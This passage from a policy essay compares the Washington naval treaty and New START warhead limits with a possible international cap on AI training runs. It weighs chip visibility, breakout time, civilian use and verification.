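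That standard doesn't specify a number of warheads or days of warning, unlike the one-year target behind the Iran deal. How much warning a government needs depends on how it plans to respond. The United States would need months of warning if it had to add warheads to its own missiles to offset Russian cheating, but much less if its submarines at sea could retaliate whatever Russia did.

In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating or breakout under New START, partly because of the inspections and partly because American forces were survivable and flexible. A few hundred extra warheads would not help Russia destroy submarines it could not find. The American reserve also made Russian cheating less worrying, because the United States could respond by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles and bombers. This made the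 treaty easier for the United States to accept, although the same reserve worried Russia.

The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says Russia failed to allow inspections from 2022 and stopped providing required data after announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. Russia still claimed to be keeping within the main limits. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) says each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from a distance, but would grow less sure about the warheads on them. American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

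The United States did not upload stored warheads in response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is highly critical of Russia's record, wrote in June that Washington had kept to the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026 and apparently still did. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not formally reply before the deadline.

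For about three years, then, two rivals mostly refrained from loading stored warheads onto their deployed forces, though they could have done so and could not inspect each other. They may have held back because each could respond in kind, but also because extra warheads were of little use to either. Loading them would also have cost money and taken submarines off patrol.

### How chips differ from ships and warheads

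| | Capital ships | Stored warheads | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hulls were hard to hide, but their quality was not | Missiles are fairly easy to count, warheads are not | Large sites are fairly easy to find, small sites are not |
| Time to break out | Several years | Days or weeks for bombers, months for submarines | Weeks or months, depending on the run and the stock |
| Civilian use | Much for shipyards, none for battleships | None | Most of what the chips do |
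| Protection for the slower side | Distance and unfortified islands | Missile submarines | Nuclear weapons, against some threats |

Chips are awkward for a treaty to handle because they can be turned to forbidden use about as quickly as stored warheads and have at least as much civilian value as shipyards. In 1922 the naval powers could leave shipyards open because a battleship took years to build, and the two years' notice required to leave the treaty covered much of that time. By contrast, a state that ignored the one-year notice period in MIRI's draft treaty could finish a large training run within weeks.

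Foreign governments could know roughly how many ships Japan had and still be wrong about what those ships could do, because Japan built its largest battleships, the *Yamato* class, in great secrecy to hide their guns and armor. Inspectors who counted every chip might similarly miss a better training algorithm.

The older treaties offer some ideas for limiting capacity that has civilian uses. The Washington treaty left merchant ships alone but banned most preparations for converting them to warships. A training cap could likewise allow commercial data centers but ban the fast connections that a large training run needs, though some ordinary services also use these connections. The cap could also follow START I's counting rule and attribute to each state the largest run its installed chips could perform within a set time, instead of the run they are performing. A state with more chips would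 then have less reason to keep them idle, but it would also be less likely to sign, as US resistance to limits on uploading in 2010 suggests.

The fortification ban is perhaps the most useful precedent for dealing with unequal fabrication capacity. Hughes could not offer Japan equal shipyards, so he accepted a limit on where the stronger navy could prepare to fight, which gave Japan more time. The United States could make a similar concession by keeping some of its chips at sites too small or too poorly connected for a large training run. This would lengthen its breakout time without destroying any chips, as long as reconnecting them was slow and easy to detect.

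No known way of storing AI chips protects them as well as a submarine protects its missiles, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. China and the United States could still rely on their nuclear weapons to deter attacks, though these may do little to prevent hacking or sabotage.

These two cases show that rivals sometimes accept limits even when one can rebuild faster, but not how often such limits last, or why. The naval and nuclear treaties differed in every row of the table, so comparing them cannot show whether slow rebuilding, good visibility or secure submarines mattered most. The politics also differed. According to the Atlantic Council's *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2026), Washington did not regard Russia as an adversary when it negotiated New START, whereas Japan's navy already treated the United States as its likely enemy in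 1922.

Both cases are also treaties that governments signed. If unequal building capacity has more often stopped rivals from reaching an agreement, the evidence would be in negotiations that failed or never began.
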